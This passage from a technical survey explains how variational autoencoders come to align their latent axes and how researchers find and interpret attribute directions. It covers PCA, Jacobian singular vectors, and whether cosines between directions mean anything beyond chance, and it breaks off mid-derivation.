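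Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a linear decoder that has two coordinates and three outputs, with columns $c_1$ = (4, −3, 5) and $c_2$ = (1, 1, −1). The squared lengths are 50 and 3, so the minimum damage is $2\sqrt{150} \approx 24.5$ times $\sigma_1\sigma_2$. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the factor to 52.4. The original columns are not quite orthogonal, but rotating the axes by about 5 degrees makes them orthogonal and reduces the factor to 23.2, the lowest value any rotation can give.

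This explains the comparison with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, then the direction at a right angle to it in which they vary most, and so on. When the columns of $J$ are orthogonal and differ in length, one latent axis is the direction that changes the image most, another is the direction at a right angle to it that changes the image most, and so on. The result is local because $J$ changes from one code to another in a nonlinear decoder.

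The proof isolates one part of the training objective by holding the reconstruction from the posterior mean fixed and minimizing the sum of the logarithms of the noise damage. VAE training does not literally do this. Also, orthogonal columns alone do not show that the axes match the principal directions of the data. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) points out this gap and supplies the missing step for linear VAEs, again with a simplified objective.

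### Removing the diagonal restriction

The latent axes are at right angles in every model, so the testable prediction is that their effects on the image are also at right angles. Rolínek and colleagues measured this with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the Jacobian as $J = USV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are orthogonal directions in latent space, the columns of $U$ are the orthogonal image changes they cause, and $S$ contains the sizes of these changes. If $J$ has orthogonal columns of different lengths, $V$ is a signed permutation matrix, which only reorders the axes or flips their signs. The "distance to orthogonality" measures how far $V$ is from such a matrix, averaged over images, and 0 is a perfect result.

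As a control, they trained VAEs whose posterior could have any covariance matrix. The table gives the average distances.

| Dataset | β-VAE | Ordinary VAE | VAE with full covariance | Plain autoencoder | Random decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| Synthetic, linear | 0.00 | – | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear | 0.18 | – | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
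| MNIST | – | 1.59 | 1.93 | 1.83 | 2.11 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | – | 1.36 | 2.02 | 1.87 | 2.11 |

On every dataset, removing the diagonal restriction raised the distance to about that of a plain autoencoder or slightly higher, which is strong evidence that the restriction causes the alignment. But the alignment is far from complete on real images. On MNIST, the ordinary VAE's distance is only about a quarter below that of a random decoder.

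They also scored disentanglement from 0 to 1 by how much better the best coordinate predicts a known factor than the second-best. On dSprites, the β-VAE averaged 0.33 and the version with full covariance averaged 0.12. Across repeated runs of the β-VAE, models with more nearly orthogonal columns scored higher. But even 0.33 is low, so most of the factors were still spread over several coordinates.

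The argument depends on the coordinates changing the image by different amounts. If two factors change the image equally, the Jacobian's columns remain orthogonal under any rotation of the two axes, and every rotation gives the same loss. Rolínek and colleagues tested this on synthetic data made from a square. When both sides had the same length, the latent axes pointed in a different direction in each run and the average disentanglement score was 0.51. Stretching one side by a factor of 1.2 raised the score to 0.76, and a factor of 1.5 raised it to 0.98. *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian $L_1$ Regularization* (2021) addresses such ties by adding a penalty on the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries, which favours axes that each change only a few pixels.

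### What unlabelled images cannot settle

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any prior with independent coordinates, infinitely many transformations mix every coordinate with every other and leave the distribution of codes unchanged. A decoder that first undoes the transformation produces the same distribution of images. If one set of coordinates matches the true factors, the transformed set does not, and no amount of unlabelled data is enough to distinguish the two. Rotation is an example for a normal prior, but the theorem also covers priors without rotational symmetry, such as a uniform distribution on a cube. Disentanglement without labels therefore requires assumptions about both the model and the data.

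"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports experiments on more than 12,000 models, trained on seven datasets with six methods, six regularization strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Models with a poor setting often scored higher than models with a good one because they had a better seed.

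They also found no dependable way to pick the good models without labels. The reconstruction error, the KL term and the ELBO showed no clear correlation with the disentanglement scores. Settings that had scored well on one dataset by one measure did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials when both the dataset and the measure changed. A researcher can therefore train a VAE without labels but may need them to check whether its axes are good.

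Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, reconciled the theorem with the alignment that Rolínek and colleagues had found. The theorem compares models by the distribution of images they generate, whereas VAE training also depends on how well the encoder can approximate the posterior. If the true posterior is a diagonal Gaussian with unequal variances, rotating the codes turns it into a distribution that the encoder cannot output. The rotated model generates the same images but has a worse ELBO. The only rotations that do not worsen the ELBO are those that reorder or flip the axes, or that mix coordinates with equal variances.

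Kumar and Poole trained VAEs on 4,000 two-dimensional data points made from two known factors, one with twice the effect of the other. They varied the random starts and training time, then measured the angle between the learned and true axes. With a diagonal posterior, the runs with the best ELBO reached the same solution, apart from the order and sign of the axes. Results can still vary with the random seed in practice. Kumar and Poole suggest that many practical runs stop at solutions that are not optimal, and that limited data or the disentanglement scores themselves may add to the differences.

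They also made the connection between the posterior and the decoder more general. For a Gaussian decoder with a variance of 1, and neglecting the decoder's curvature, the best posterior covariance is

$$\Sigma_{z|x} \approx \left(I + \tfrac{1}{\beta} J^\top J\right)^{-1}$$

The entry of $J^\top J$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product $c_i \cdot c_j$ of two columns of $J$. A diagonal posterior covariance favours decoders in which these dot products are zero when $i \neq j$, so training encourages each coordinate to have a separate effect. If the designer allows correlated noise within groups of coordinates, only columns from different groups need to be orthogonal. Kumar and Poole observed this block pattern on MNIST.

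### When the data have convenient axes

Even if training produces a unique set of axes, they may not be the ones people would name. Zietlow and colleagues argued that VAEs do well on standard test datasets because the factors used to make the images happen to coincide with the local principal directions. They tested this by slightly changing the images while keeping every factor the same.

They first trained several β-VAEs and selected the most disentangled and the most entangled. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image that made the entangled code easier to decode and the disentangled code harder. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 0.1 on dSprites, where the original pixels are 0 or 1, and by at most 0.175 on Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-generated objects in a coloured room. Finally, they trained new models on the altered images and measured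 the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, this is the difference between the information about it in the most informative coordinate and in the second most informative, divided by the factor's entropy. The average over factors is 1 if, for each factor, one coordinate holds all the information and the others hold none.

| Model and dataset | Original images | Altered images | Images with random noise |
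|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, Shapes3D | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| β-VAE, dSprites | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Permutation Contrastive Learning, Shapes3D | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, the altered images lowered the β-VAE's score almost to that of a plain autoencoder, which scored 0.06. Random noise of the same maximum size did not lower the score. The result on dSprites is less clear, because random noise alone also lowered the score there. The altered images did not affect Permutation Contrastive Learning, which is not based on a VAE and uses the order of images in a sequence. The factors could therefore still be recovered from the altered images, but a VAE no longer placed them on separate axes.

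A network generated the patterns specifically to defeat VAEs, so the experiment does not show how often natural images have the same problem. Zietlow and colleagues leave that question open. There is no particular reason to expect a smile to be a principal direction of pixel variation in photographs of faces, since a change of background affects far more pixels.

*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) argues that disentanglement comes from the reconstruction error, because distances between images, as the error measures them, happen to correlate with the factors that researchers chose. It also rejects the regularization term and special algorithmic choices as causes. The full-covariance control counts against this stronger claim, since disentanglement largely disappeared even though the data and the reconstruction error stayed the same. Disentanglement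 seems to require both a diagonal posterior to fix the axes and a reconstruction error under which the best axes are also meaningful. A VAE that measures reconstruction error on network features, such as Larsen and colleagues' model, may therefore have different axes from one trained on the same photographs with pixel error.

### When unique axes are also the true ones

Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, earlier titled *Unpicking Data at the Seams*, worked out when the axes are both unique and correct. The analysis replaces the earlier approximations with an exact equation. For a Gaussian decoder with mean $g(z)$ and variance $\tau^2$, the best Gaussian posterior satisfies

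$$\Sigma_x^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta\tau^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[J^\top J - (x - g(z))^\top H\right]$$

where $H$ contains the decoder's second derivatives. A diagonal posterior can satisfy the equation in full only if the average of the whole bracket is diagonal. That does not force $J^\top J$ to be diagonal at every code, because the two terms can cancel each other and the average can hide differences between codes. The equation also applies only where the posteriors have support. Allen offers these gaps as a possible reason why disentanglement is so inconsistent in practice.

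The same paper defines disentanglement as a property of the distribution of decoded images. Each latent axis must control one component of the image, and these components must be statistically independent. Allen proved that this holds exactly when the decoder meets two conditions almost everywhere:

- The columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal.
- The length of each column depends only on its own coordinate.

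If the data-generating process and the trained decoder both meet these conditions and produce the same distribution, they have the same components up to order and sign, except in special cases. The components are then identifiable, meaning that the data and the model class determine them.

The second condition is hard to meet. Shifting a large square by one pixel changes more pixels than shifting a small square, so the effect of position depends on size. The factors of dSprites therefore do not strictly satisfy the theorem's assumptions, even though they are independent. Nobody knows the true generating process for face photographs, so nobody can check whether it satisfies them. The theorem shows that the general impossibility result has exceptions, but it does not guarantee that the axes of any particular face model match the true factors.

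Allen's experiments support the mechanism. On dSprites, disentanglement and the orthogonality of the columns broadly increased with $\beta$ when the posterior was diagonal, but showed no clear trend when the posterior had a full covariance matrix. Allen argues that a higher $\beta$ widens the posteriors, so the pressure towards orthogonality applies over more of the latent space. Starting with $\beta = 1$ and lowering it to 0.001 during training gave sharp images and good disentanglement.

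On CelebA, with $\beta = 4$ and a diagonal posterior, individual coordinates controlled background shade, head orientation, lighting and background colour. With a full covariance matrix, the traversals mixed these properties more, although image quality was similar. Most of the separated properties affect large areas of the picture, as expected from axes that follow pixel variation. Allen's examples do not include attributes that people commonly label, such as eyeglasses.

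### Principal components of the codes

If no single coordinate isolates an attribute, a direction that combines several coordinates might. A common way to look for such directions is to apply PCA to many latent codes. *SEMASIA* (2026) traces the practice of interpreting principal directions as meaningful back to latent semantic analysis, which decomposes a table of how often each word occurs in each document.

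In a VAE that matches its prior well, PCA has little to find. The sampled codes vary equally in every direction, and the covariance of the posterior means differs from theirs only by the sampling noise:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mu) = \mathrm{Cov}(z) - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2)\right]$$

If $\mathrm{Cov}(z)$ is the identity matrix, the right-hand side is diagonal, and the principal components are the latent axes, ordered by how active they are. PCA finds directions oblique to these axes only to the extent that the distribution of codes differs from the prior.

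Such departures are common. Locatello and colleagues found that the coordinates of sampled codes were nearly uncorrelated under strong regularization, while the coordinates of the posterior means were often more correlated. A small remaining covariance can produce this difference. For example, a covariance of 0.01 gives a correlation of 0.01 between two sampled coordinates that each have a variance of 1, but a correlation of 0.5 between their posterior means if those each have a variance of only 0.02. PCA can then tilt the axes of coordinates that barely affect the image. PCA has more structure to find in autoencoders with a very small $\beta$, including those whose colour axes are discussed later.

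Evidence that principal components can be meaningful comes mostly from other generative models. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) applies PCA to activations inside a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Some of the components changed pose, smile, gender or age. The paper also compares the two leading components with random directions of the same length. Small steps along the random directions changed the image little, and larger ones quickly degraded it. The comparison shows that not just any direction produces a recognisable edit.

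*PCA-VAE* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) builds PCA into the model itself. The encoder's output passes through a layer that keeps only its components along a set of orthogonal directions, and the model updates these directions during training so that they capture the most variance. This design orders the autoencoder's axes by variance. Despite its name, the model has no sampling noise and no KL term, and its only loss is the reconstruction error. It therefore lacks the mechanism that aligns the axes of an ordinary VAE.

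Lu and colleagues trained the model on 30,000 celebrity faces and varied each of the first five components of one held-out face between −2 and 2. Judged by eye, these components changed the illumination, the head pose, how masculine or feminine the face looked, the shading and the amount of hair. Later components separated attributes less cleanly. Moving the eighth in one direction added a smile and made the face more feminine, and moving it in the other made the face sad and more masculine. The tenth often added sunglasses together with masculine features. Lu and colleagues suggest that these combinations reflect which attributes occur together in the photographs.

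All these components are at right angles, including the two that mix attributes. PCA returns the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, which is symmetric, and the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen to be orthogonal. The right angles would appear even if the codes were random numbers. PCA removes only linear correlation, so two components can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. A cosine of 0 between two principal components is therefore no evidence that they stand for independent concepts.

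### Singular vectors of the decoder Jacobian

PCA on codes uses only the encoder's output. Another method uses the right singular vectors of the decoder's Jacobian, which are the columns of $V$ in $J = USV^\top$. The first is the direction in which a small step changes the image most. The second is the direction that changes it most among those perpendicular to the first.

Singular vectors can find useful directions even when the latent axes are not aligned with them. In the linear example above, turning the axes by 45 degrees gave columns with squared lengths of 30.5 and 22.5 and a cosine of 0.90 between them, so both coordinates changed the output in much the same way. The singular vectors of this turned decoder are about (0.76, 0.65) and (−0.65, 0.76). A unit step along the first changes the output by 7.1, a unit step along the second changes it by 1.6, and the two changes are orthogonal.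 Training with a diagonal posterior would have aligned the axes with these same two directions.

In a nonlinear decoder, the singular vectors change from code to code, so following one usually traces a curve. Allen's review of earlier work describes using such paths to find disentangled changes in GANs. A straight edit along a singular vector is reliable only near the code where the vector was computed. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) avoids this dependence by decomposing the generator's trained weights, which are the same for all images.

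Ranking directions by the size of the image change has the same drawback as using the VAE's own axes: a faint change of background can rank above a smile. The ranking also depends on how the latent coordinates are scaled, which a later section addresses with the pullback metric. Like principal components, right singular vectors are orthogonal by construction, because they are eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix $J^\top J$. Their closeness to the latent axes, which Rolínek and colleagues measured, can count as a finding because the construction does not guarantee it.

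### Directions at any angle

Some methods do not require directions to be at right angles. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020) trains a set of candidate directions together with a second network, the reconstructor, which receives an image before and after an edit and predicts which direction was used and how large the step was. Directions with distinct and consistent effects make this task easier, so training favours them. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) adopts the method because interpretable directions need not be orthogonal. Training still influences the angles, since it rewards directions whose effects look different from one another.

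Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, wanted to score disentanglement along arbitrary directions, because scores such as MIG penalize a model whose factors lie at an angle to the axes. Their method needs the true factor values, so it evaluates models trained without labels but does not itself work without them. It has four steps:

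1. Select images that share one value of a factor, such as wall colour, and differ in everything else.
2. Encode them and find the direction in which the codes vary least.
3. Repeat this for other values of the factor.
4. Combine the results into the single direction that agrees best with all of them.

They then computed MIG on the codes' positions along these directions instead of along the axes. For an ordinary VAE on Shapes3D, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.15. For AVAE, a variant by the same researchers that has a deterministic encoder and matches the overall distribution of codes to the prior, it rose from 0.08 to 0.67. AVAE had separated the factors well, but along directions that varying one coordinate at a time would not have revealed. Using the same kind of labels to choose the directions and to score them should raise the score somewhat, but that would not explain why the two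 models differ so much.

The method finds each factor's direction separately, so the angles between the directions are real measurements. All the directions were nearly perpendicular for AVAE, but several were not for a Wasserstein autoencoder, which had a lower score. Saha and colleagues interpret small angles as a sign of entanglement, which is reasonable for Shapes3D, whose factors are independent.

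However, their directions are better suited to reading a factor than to editing it. Suppose that factor $a$ moves the code along (1, 0) and factor $b$ moves it along (1, 1). When $a$ is fixed and $b$ varies, the codes don't vary along (1, −1), so the method assigns that direction to $a$. The code's component along (1, −1) depends only on $a$, but moving the code by (1, −1) raises $a$ by 2 and lowers $b$ by 1. The direction is a filter in Haufe and colleagues' sense, and it matches the editing direction only if the factors' effects on the code are orthogonal. The least-variance step can also select passive coordinates by mistake, because they hardly vary whichever factor is fixed. Saha and colleagues limited this risk by using only six coordinates, about as many as there are factors, but it remains when a model leaves some of the six unused.

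## What are angles between directions taken to mean?

Researchers usually take a small angle between two directions to mean that the concepts are related, a right angle that they are independent, and an obtuse angle that they are opposed or exclude each other. A strongly negative cosine between CelebA's "male" and "wearing lipstick" would then mean that the two rarely occur together. Cosines near 0 between "eyeglasses" and most other attributes would mean that all kinds of people wear glasses. A mathematical argument supports this reading, but only under conditions that VAE codes often don't meet. Chance can also produce larger cosines than the number of latent coordinates suggests.

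### The argument for the usual reading

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, gave the argument for GANs, whose codes come directly from a standard normal distribution. They assumed that the strength of an attribute in the generated face, its score, is proportional to the code's position along a unit vector $n$:

$$s(z) = \lambda \, n \cdot z$$

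The vector $n$ is perpendicular to the boundary between codes with and without the attribute, so it is a probe direction. Two attributes then have scores with the covariance

$$\mathbb{E}[s_1 s_2] = \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \, n_1^\top \, \mathbb{E}[z z^\top] \, n_2 = \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \, (n_1 \cdot n_2)$$

because $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ is the identity matrix for standard normal codes. The scores have standard deviations $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and dividing by these leaves $n_1 \cdot n_2$. The cosine between the directions is therefore the correlation between the scores across all generated faces. The scores are also jointly normal, so a right angle makes them fully independent.

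Under the same assumptions, an obtuse angle makes two attributes less likely to occur together but does not rule it out. Suppose a face has an attribute whenever its score is positive, so half of all faces have each one. A random code is equally likely to point in any direction within the plane of the two vectors, so the share of faces with both attributes is (180° − θ)/360°, where θ is the angle between the vectors. The share is 25% at 90°, 17% at 120° (where the cosine is −0.5), and 0 only at 180°.

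Shen and colleagues tested the assumption by training linear SVMs on a GAN's codes for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. On 480,000 random codes, accuracy ranged from 75% for age to 90% for pose, so a flat boundary fits these attributes fairly well but not exactly. They then compared the cosines between the attribute directions with the correlations between attribute scores in about 500,000 generated faces. The two measures gave similar results, with pose and smile nearly orthogonal to the other attributes.

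VAE codes come from an encoder, and the covariance of their posterior means, $C$, is generally not the identity. The correlation between two scores is then

$$\rho = \frac{n_1^\top C \, n_2}{\sqrt{(n_1^\top C \, n_1)(n_2^\top C \, n_2)}}$$

which can be far from the cosine. Suppose that two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 0.9 and 0.05, and that the directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). They are at a right angle, but their scores have a correlation of 0.89, because both depend mainly on the first coordinate. A right angle between probe directions on posterior means is therefore compatible with two attributes that nearly always rise together. The argument also does not cover mean-difference vectors, unless the codes vary equally in all directions and the two kinds of direction coincide.

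### Face attributes in a VAE

Hou and colleagues made early use of the reading for VAEs. They computed mean-difference vectors for 13 CelebA attributes in a 100-dimensional latent space, then calculated the Pearson correlation between every pair of vectors. "Attractive" correlated strongly and positively with makeup, and negatively with "male" and gray hair. Baldness correlated positively with gray hair and eyeglasses, and negatively with "young". Smiling had almost no correlation with most attributes and a weak negative one with pale skin.

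Hou and colleagues judged these results by whether they made sense. They wrote that attractiveness correlates with makeup because people generally consider women more attractive and women use more makeup. They suggested that smiling correlates with many other attributes because it is such a common expression. They concluded that the latent space had captured conceptual information about faces. But the same pattern would appear if the vectors only reflected which labels occur together in CelebA, which the next section examines.

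Pearson correlation is closely related to the cosine. For two direction vectors, it is the cosine after subtracting from each vector the average of its own entries:

$$r = \frac{(v - \bar v) \cdot (w - \bar w)}{\|v - \bar v\| \, \|w - \bar w\|}$$

Cosine and Pearson correlation can disagree badly in a space with few dimensions. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.71 but a Pearson correlation of −1. If the model had learned its second coordinate with the opposite sign, it would produce the same images, and the vectors would be (1, −2, 3) and (3, −2, 1). The cosine would still be 0.71, but the Pearson correlation would be 0.68. An arbitrary choice of sign can make two concepts appear opposite or related under Pearson correlation, but it never affects the cosine.

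In a large latent space, the difference between a correlation and a cosine is usually negligible. The signs of the axes are arbitrary, so the entries of a vector tend to average close to zero. Subtracting their mean removes, on average, $1/d$ of the squared length of a vector with $d$ coordinates. That is 0.2% in a model with 512 coordinates and 1% in Hou and colleagues' model, so their correlations are nearly the same as cosines.

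Sampling error matters more. In the earlier example with 1,000 faces per group, the number Hou and colleagues used, the estimated vector for a weak attribute had a cosine of only about 0.75 to the true one. If two attributes are both this weak and their errors are independent, the cosine between their estimates is about 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56 times the true cosine, so a true cosine of 0.8 would appear as about 0.45. Sampling error therefore pushes angles towards 90 degrees and can make a weak attribute look independent of everything else. This is unlikely to explain the result for smiling, because probes detect smiling easily in the same model's codes.

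### How large a cosine chance produces

Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. To see why, take a fixed unit vector and a random one, and rotate the space until the fixed vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate $u_1$ of the random vector. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square is $1/d$ on average. Positive and negative values of $u_1$ are equally likely, so the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

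$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also gives the exact probability density of the cosine $c$ between two random directions in $d$ dimensions, which is proportional to $(1-c^2)^{(d-3)/2}$. In three dimensions this density is constant, so every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely. In hundreds of dimensions it is close to a narrow normal distribution, and over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within three standard deviations of 0. The paper treats cosines outside this range as meaningful.

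| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Three standard deviations | Corresponding angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 37° to 143° |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 73° to 107° |
| 128 | 0.088 | 0.27 | 75° to 105° |
| 512 | 0.044 | 0.13 | 82° to 98° |

Comparing more pairs of attributes also produces more large cosines by chance. Hou and colleagues' 13 attributes form 78 pairs. If the attribute vectors were random, three or four of these pairs would have a cosine beyond ±0.2. All 40 CelebA attributes form 780 pairs, and about two of these would exceed even the three-standard-deviation threshold by chance.

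Large cosines often arise by chance in spaces with very few dimensions. López and Triesch plotted faces in a plane with rate and distortion as its axes, then compared the direction in which attractiveness ratings rise with the direction in which the ELBO rises. The cosines for their twelve models ranged from 0.905 to 0.997. A random direction in a plane would reach 0.905 about one time in seven, so the value for a single model is weak evidence. The agreement of all twelve is much stronger evidence, although the models were tested on the same faces and ratings and are not independent trials.

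A latent space can also have far fewer useful dimensions than coordinates. Nagano, Karakida and Okada (2017), in *Concept Formation and Dynamics of Repeated Inference in Deep Generative Models*, trained a VAE with 100 latent coordinates on MNIST digits and found that only 14 were active. Fourteen principal components accounted for all the variance of the codes, and nine accounted for 70% of it. Mean-difference vectors in this model have almost no length outside the 14 active coordinates. The three-standard-deviation threshold is therefore at least 0.80, compared with 0.30 if all 100 coordinates are counted.

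Coordinates can also be partly active. A graded count is the participation ratio, which Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, describe as a measure of effective dimensionality:

$$R = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the codes along principal component $j$. If all $d$ variances are equal, $R = d$, and if one component has all the variance, $R = 1$.

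The participation ratio $R$ gives the chance level for cosines between mean-difference vectors. Splitting the images into two groups at random and subtracting the average codes produces a random vector whose components tend to be largest in the directions where the codes vary most. For two such vectors from separate splits, the dot product has a variance proportional to $\sum_j \lambda_j^2$, and the product of the squared lengths is close to $(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2$ times the same constant. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt R$. If 20 of 128 coordinates have variance 0.9 and the other 108 have variance 0.01, $R$ is about 22 and the standard deviation is 0.21, compared with 0.088 if all 128 variances were equal.

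Probe directions have a different chance level. Ordinary linear regression divides by the variances, so with random labels its weights are largest in the coordinates that vary least. In the same example, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.10, and the angle depends almost entirely on the 108 coordinates that the model hardly uses. Researchers can get a baseline for a particular model and method without these calculations by shuffling the labels and recomputing the directions in the same way.

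### Digits at nearly right angles

Handwritten digits are a useful test of the usual reading because they are known to exclude each other, since each image shows exactly one digit. Nagano and colleagues averaged the posterior means for each digit and computed the cosines between the ten averages. The cosines between different digits were all close to 0. Under the usual reading, this would wrongly imply that the digits are independent.

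Much of this result follows from arithmetic. Nagano and colleagues measured each average from the origin of the latent space, not from the average of the other digits. The KL term encourages codes to centre on the origin, and the digits are about equally common in MNIST, so the ten averages should roughly add up to zero. If $k$ vectors of length 1 add up to zero and $\bar c$ is the average cosine between different vectors, then

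$$0 = \left\| \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i \right\|^2 = k + k(k-1)\,\bar c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar c = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

For ten digits the average cosine is −0.11, an angle of 96 degrees. Exclusive categories can therefore have nearly orthogonal directions just because there are many of them. With three vectors it is −0.5, so *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses 120 degrees, not 90, as the reference angle for three vectors of similar length that add up to about zero.

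The angle also depends on which averages the researcher subtracts. Suppose that the ten digit averages are all equally far apart. The directions from the average 0 to the average 3 and to the average 8 are two sides of an equilateral triangle, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and its cosine is 0.5. Under the usual reading, 3 and 8 would count as related concepts. If both directions were measured from the origin instead, 3 and 8 would count as nearly independent in the same model.

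The digit averages still seem more evenly spread than random vectors would be. With 14 active coordinates, random vectors would typically have cosines of around 0.27 in magnitude, and some of the 45 pairs would have much larger ones. Nagano and colleagues found cosines near zero for all pairs. Training may produce this spacing because the decoder has to tell the digits apart while the KL term keeps all the codes close to the origin.

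They also trained models with 2, 5, 10 and 20 latent coordinates, and the averages became less orthogonal as the number of coordinates fell. This was unavoidable in the smallest models, because a space with $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ mutually orthogonal vectors. Among ten vectors in a plane, at least two must be within 36 degrees of each other. An acute angle between the averages for two digits in such a model may show only that the latent space has too few dimensions.

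Nagano and colleagues connected the angles to the model's behaviour. They swapped the brightness values of a random 20% of an image's pixels, then repeatedly encoded and decoded the result. In models with 10 or more coordinates, the code first moved towards the average for its digit and then towards a particular image. With 2 or 5 coordinates, it did not approach the average in this way. They suggested that the code approaches the average only if the averages for different digits are orthogonal. But changing the number of coordinates also changes how much information the code can hold, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the angles. In a later paper, *Collective dynamics of repeated inference in variational autoencoder rapidly find cluster structure* (2020), they found similar behaviour on images of clothing.

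### Orthogonality among meaningless concepts

Work on language models shows that orthogonality can easily be mistaken for a meaningful finding. Earlier papers reported that the directions for hierarchical concepts, such as "animal" and "mammal", were orthogonal in a specific way that reflected the hierarchy. In 2025, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same analysis on concepts that should not show this pattern (*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*).

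*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* describes three such tests. In the first, which used categories of emotion words, the words for joy were roughly orthogonal to those for sadness, although opposites would naturally be expected to have a negative cosine. The second used five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and these showed the same orthogonality as the animal categories. In the third, concept vectors computed from a random, untrained matrix of word vectors showed it too.

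Part of the explanation is the $1/\sqrt d$ rule, since language models use spaces with very many dimensions. The rest is whitening, a step that the original analysis applied to the word vectors before measuring angles. Whitening rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. If there are no more vectors than dimensions, it can make all of them exactly orthogonal, whatever they stand for. Real language models have more words than dimensions, but Golechha and colleagues argue that most vectors still end up nearly orthogonal.

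VAEs are open to the same problem. The KL term pushes the sampled codes towards a distribution that is already white, and in a latent space with 512 active dimensions, nearly every pair of unrelated vectors is almost orthogonal. One of the three readings is therefore likely to come up by chance. A cosine of 0.6 between two attributes in such a space needs an explanation, but a cosine of 0.03 would be expected even if both directions were meaningless. A claim that attribute directions are specially orthogonal would need cosines clearly closer to zero than those between directions for random groups of images.

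### The same attribute in different models

Angles can also show whether two models represent an attribute in the same way. Researchers first have to find a map from one latent space to the other, because separately trained models can differ in the order, sign and orientation of their axes, which makes comparing the vectors directly meaningless.

For face models, a linear map is often enough to translate between latent spaces. Asperti and Tonelli (2022), in *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, found that such a map between different generative models preserved most of the information. Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, fitted linear maps between five models trained on CelebA, including a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. When they applied probes trained on one model's codes to codes mapped from another, the predictions agreed best for gender-related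 attributes such as "male" and "heavy makeup". However, decoding the VAE's codes with other models gave images hardly better than those from a random encoder. Badrinath and colleagues attributed this to the detail the VAE loses when it encodes an image.

A general linear map can stretch and skew the space, which changes the angles within it. Procrustes alignment avoids this by allowing only rotations and reflections. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the codes that two models assign to the same images, with one row per image and each column centred on zero. The alignment is the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that minimizes

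$$\| X - YQ \|^2$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition $Y^\top X = USV^\top$, which gives $Q = UV^\top$. For more than two models, generalized Procrustes analysis rotates every set of codes towards a common template and adjusts the template as well.

López and Triesch used this method on their twelve VAEs, which had 128 latent coordinates each. They had trained three, with different random starts, on each of four datasets: CelebA, FairFace, FFHQ and UTKFace. The test images were 597 faces with neutral expressions from the Chicago Face Database, which no model had seen in training. An average of 25 people had rated each face's attractiveness from 1 to 7. López and Triesch divided the faces into eight groups by ethnicity and gender, subtracted the group's average code from each face's code, and standardized the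 ratings within each group. Differences in average appearance or rating between the groups therefore could not create the attractiveness direction.

The cosine between two models' attractiveness directions was high, averaging 0.833 across all 66 pairs of models and ranging from 0.764 to 0.914. It averaged 0.870 for pairs trained on the same dataset and 0.825 for pairs trained on different ones, so the choice of training photographs made little difference.

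The $1/\sqrt d$ rule, which puts 0.833 more than nine standard deviations above zero, is the wrong baseline here because shuffled ratings still gave an average of 0.632 over 1,000 shuffles.

A short calculation shows where this number comes from. In a shuffle, each face receives a wrong rating, but it receives the same wrong rating in every model. Suppose that the direction in model $a$ is the sum of the codes weighted by the ratings $y$, or $v_a = Z_a^\top y$, where $Z_a$ contains the aligned codes. If two models assigned identical codes to all faces, any list of ratings would give them identical directions. More generally, the ratings of different faces are nearly uncorrelated after shuffling, so on average only the products of a face's code in one model with the same face's code in the other remain. The typical cosine is then about

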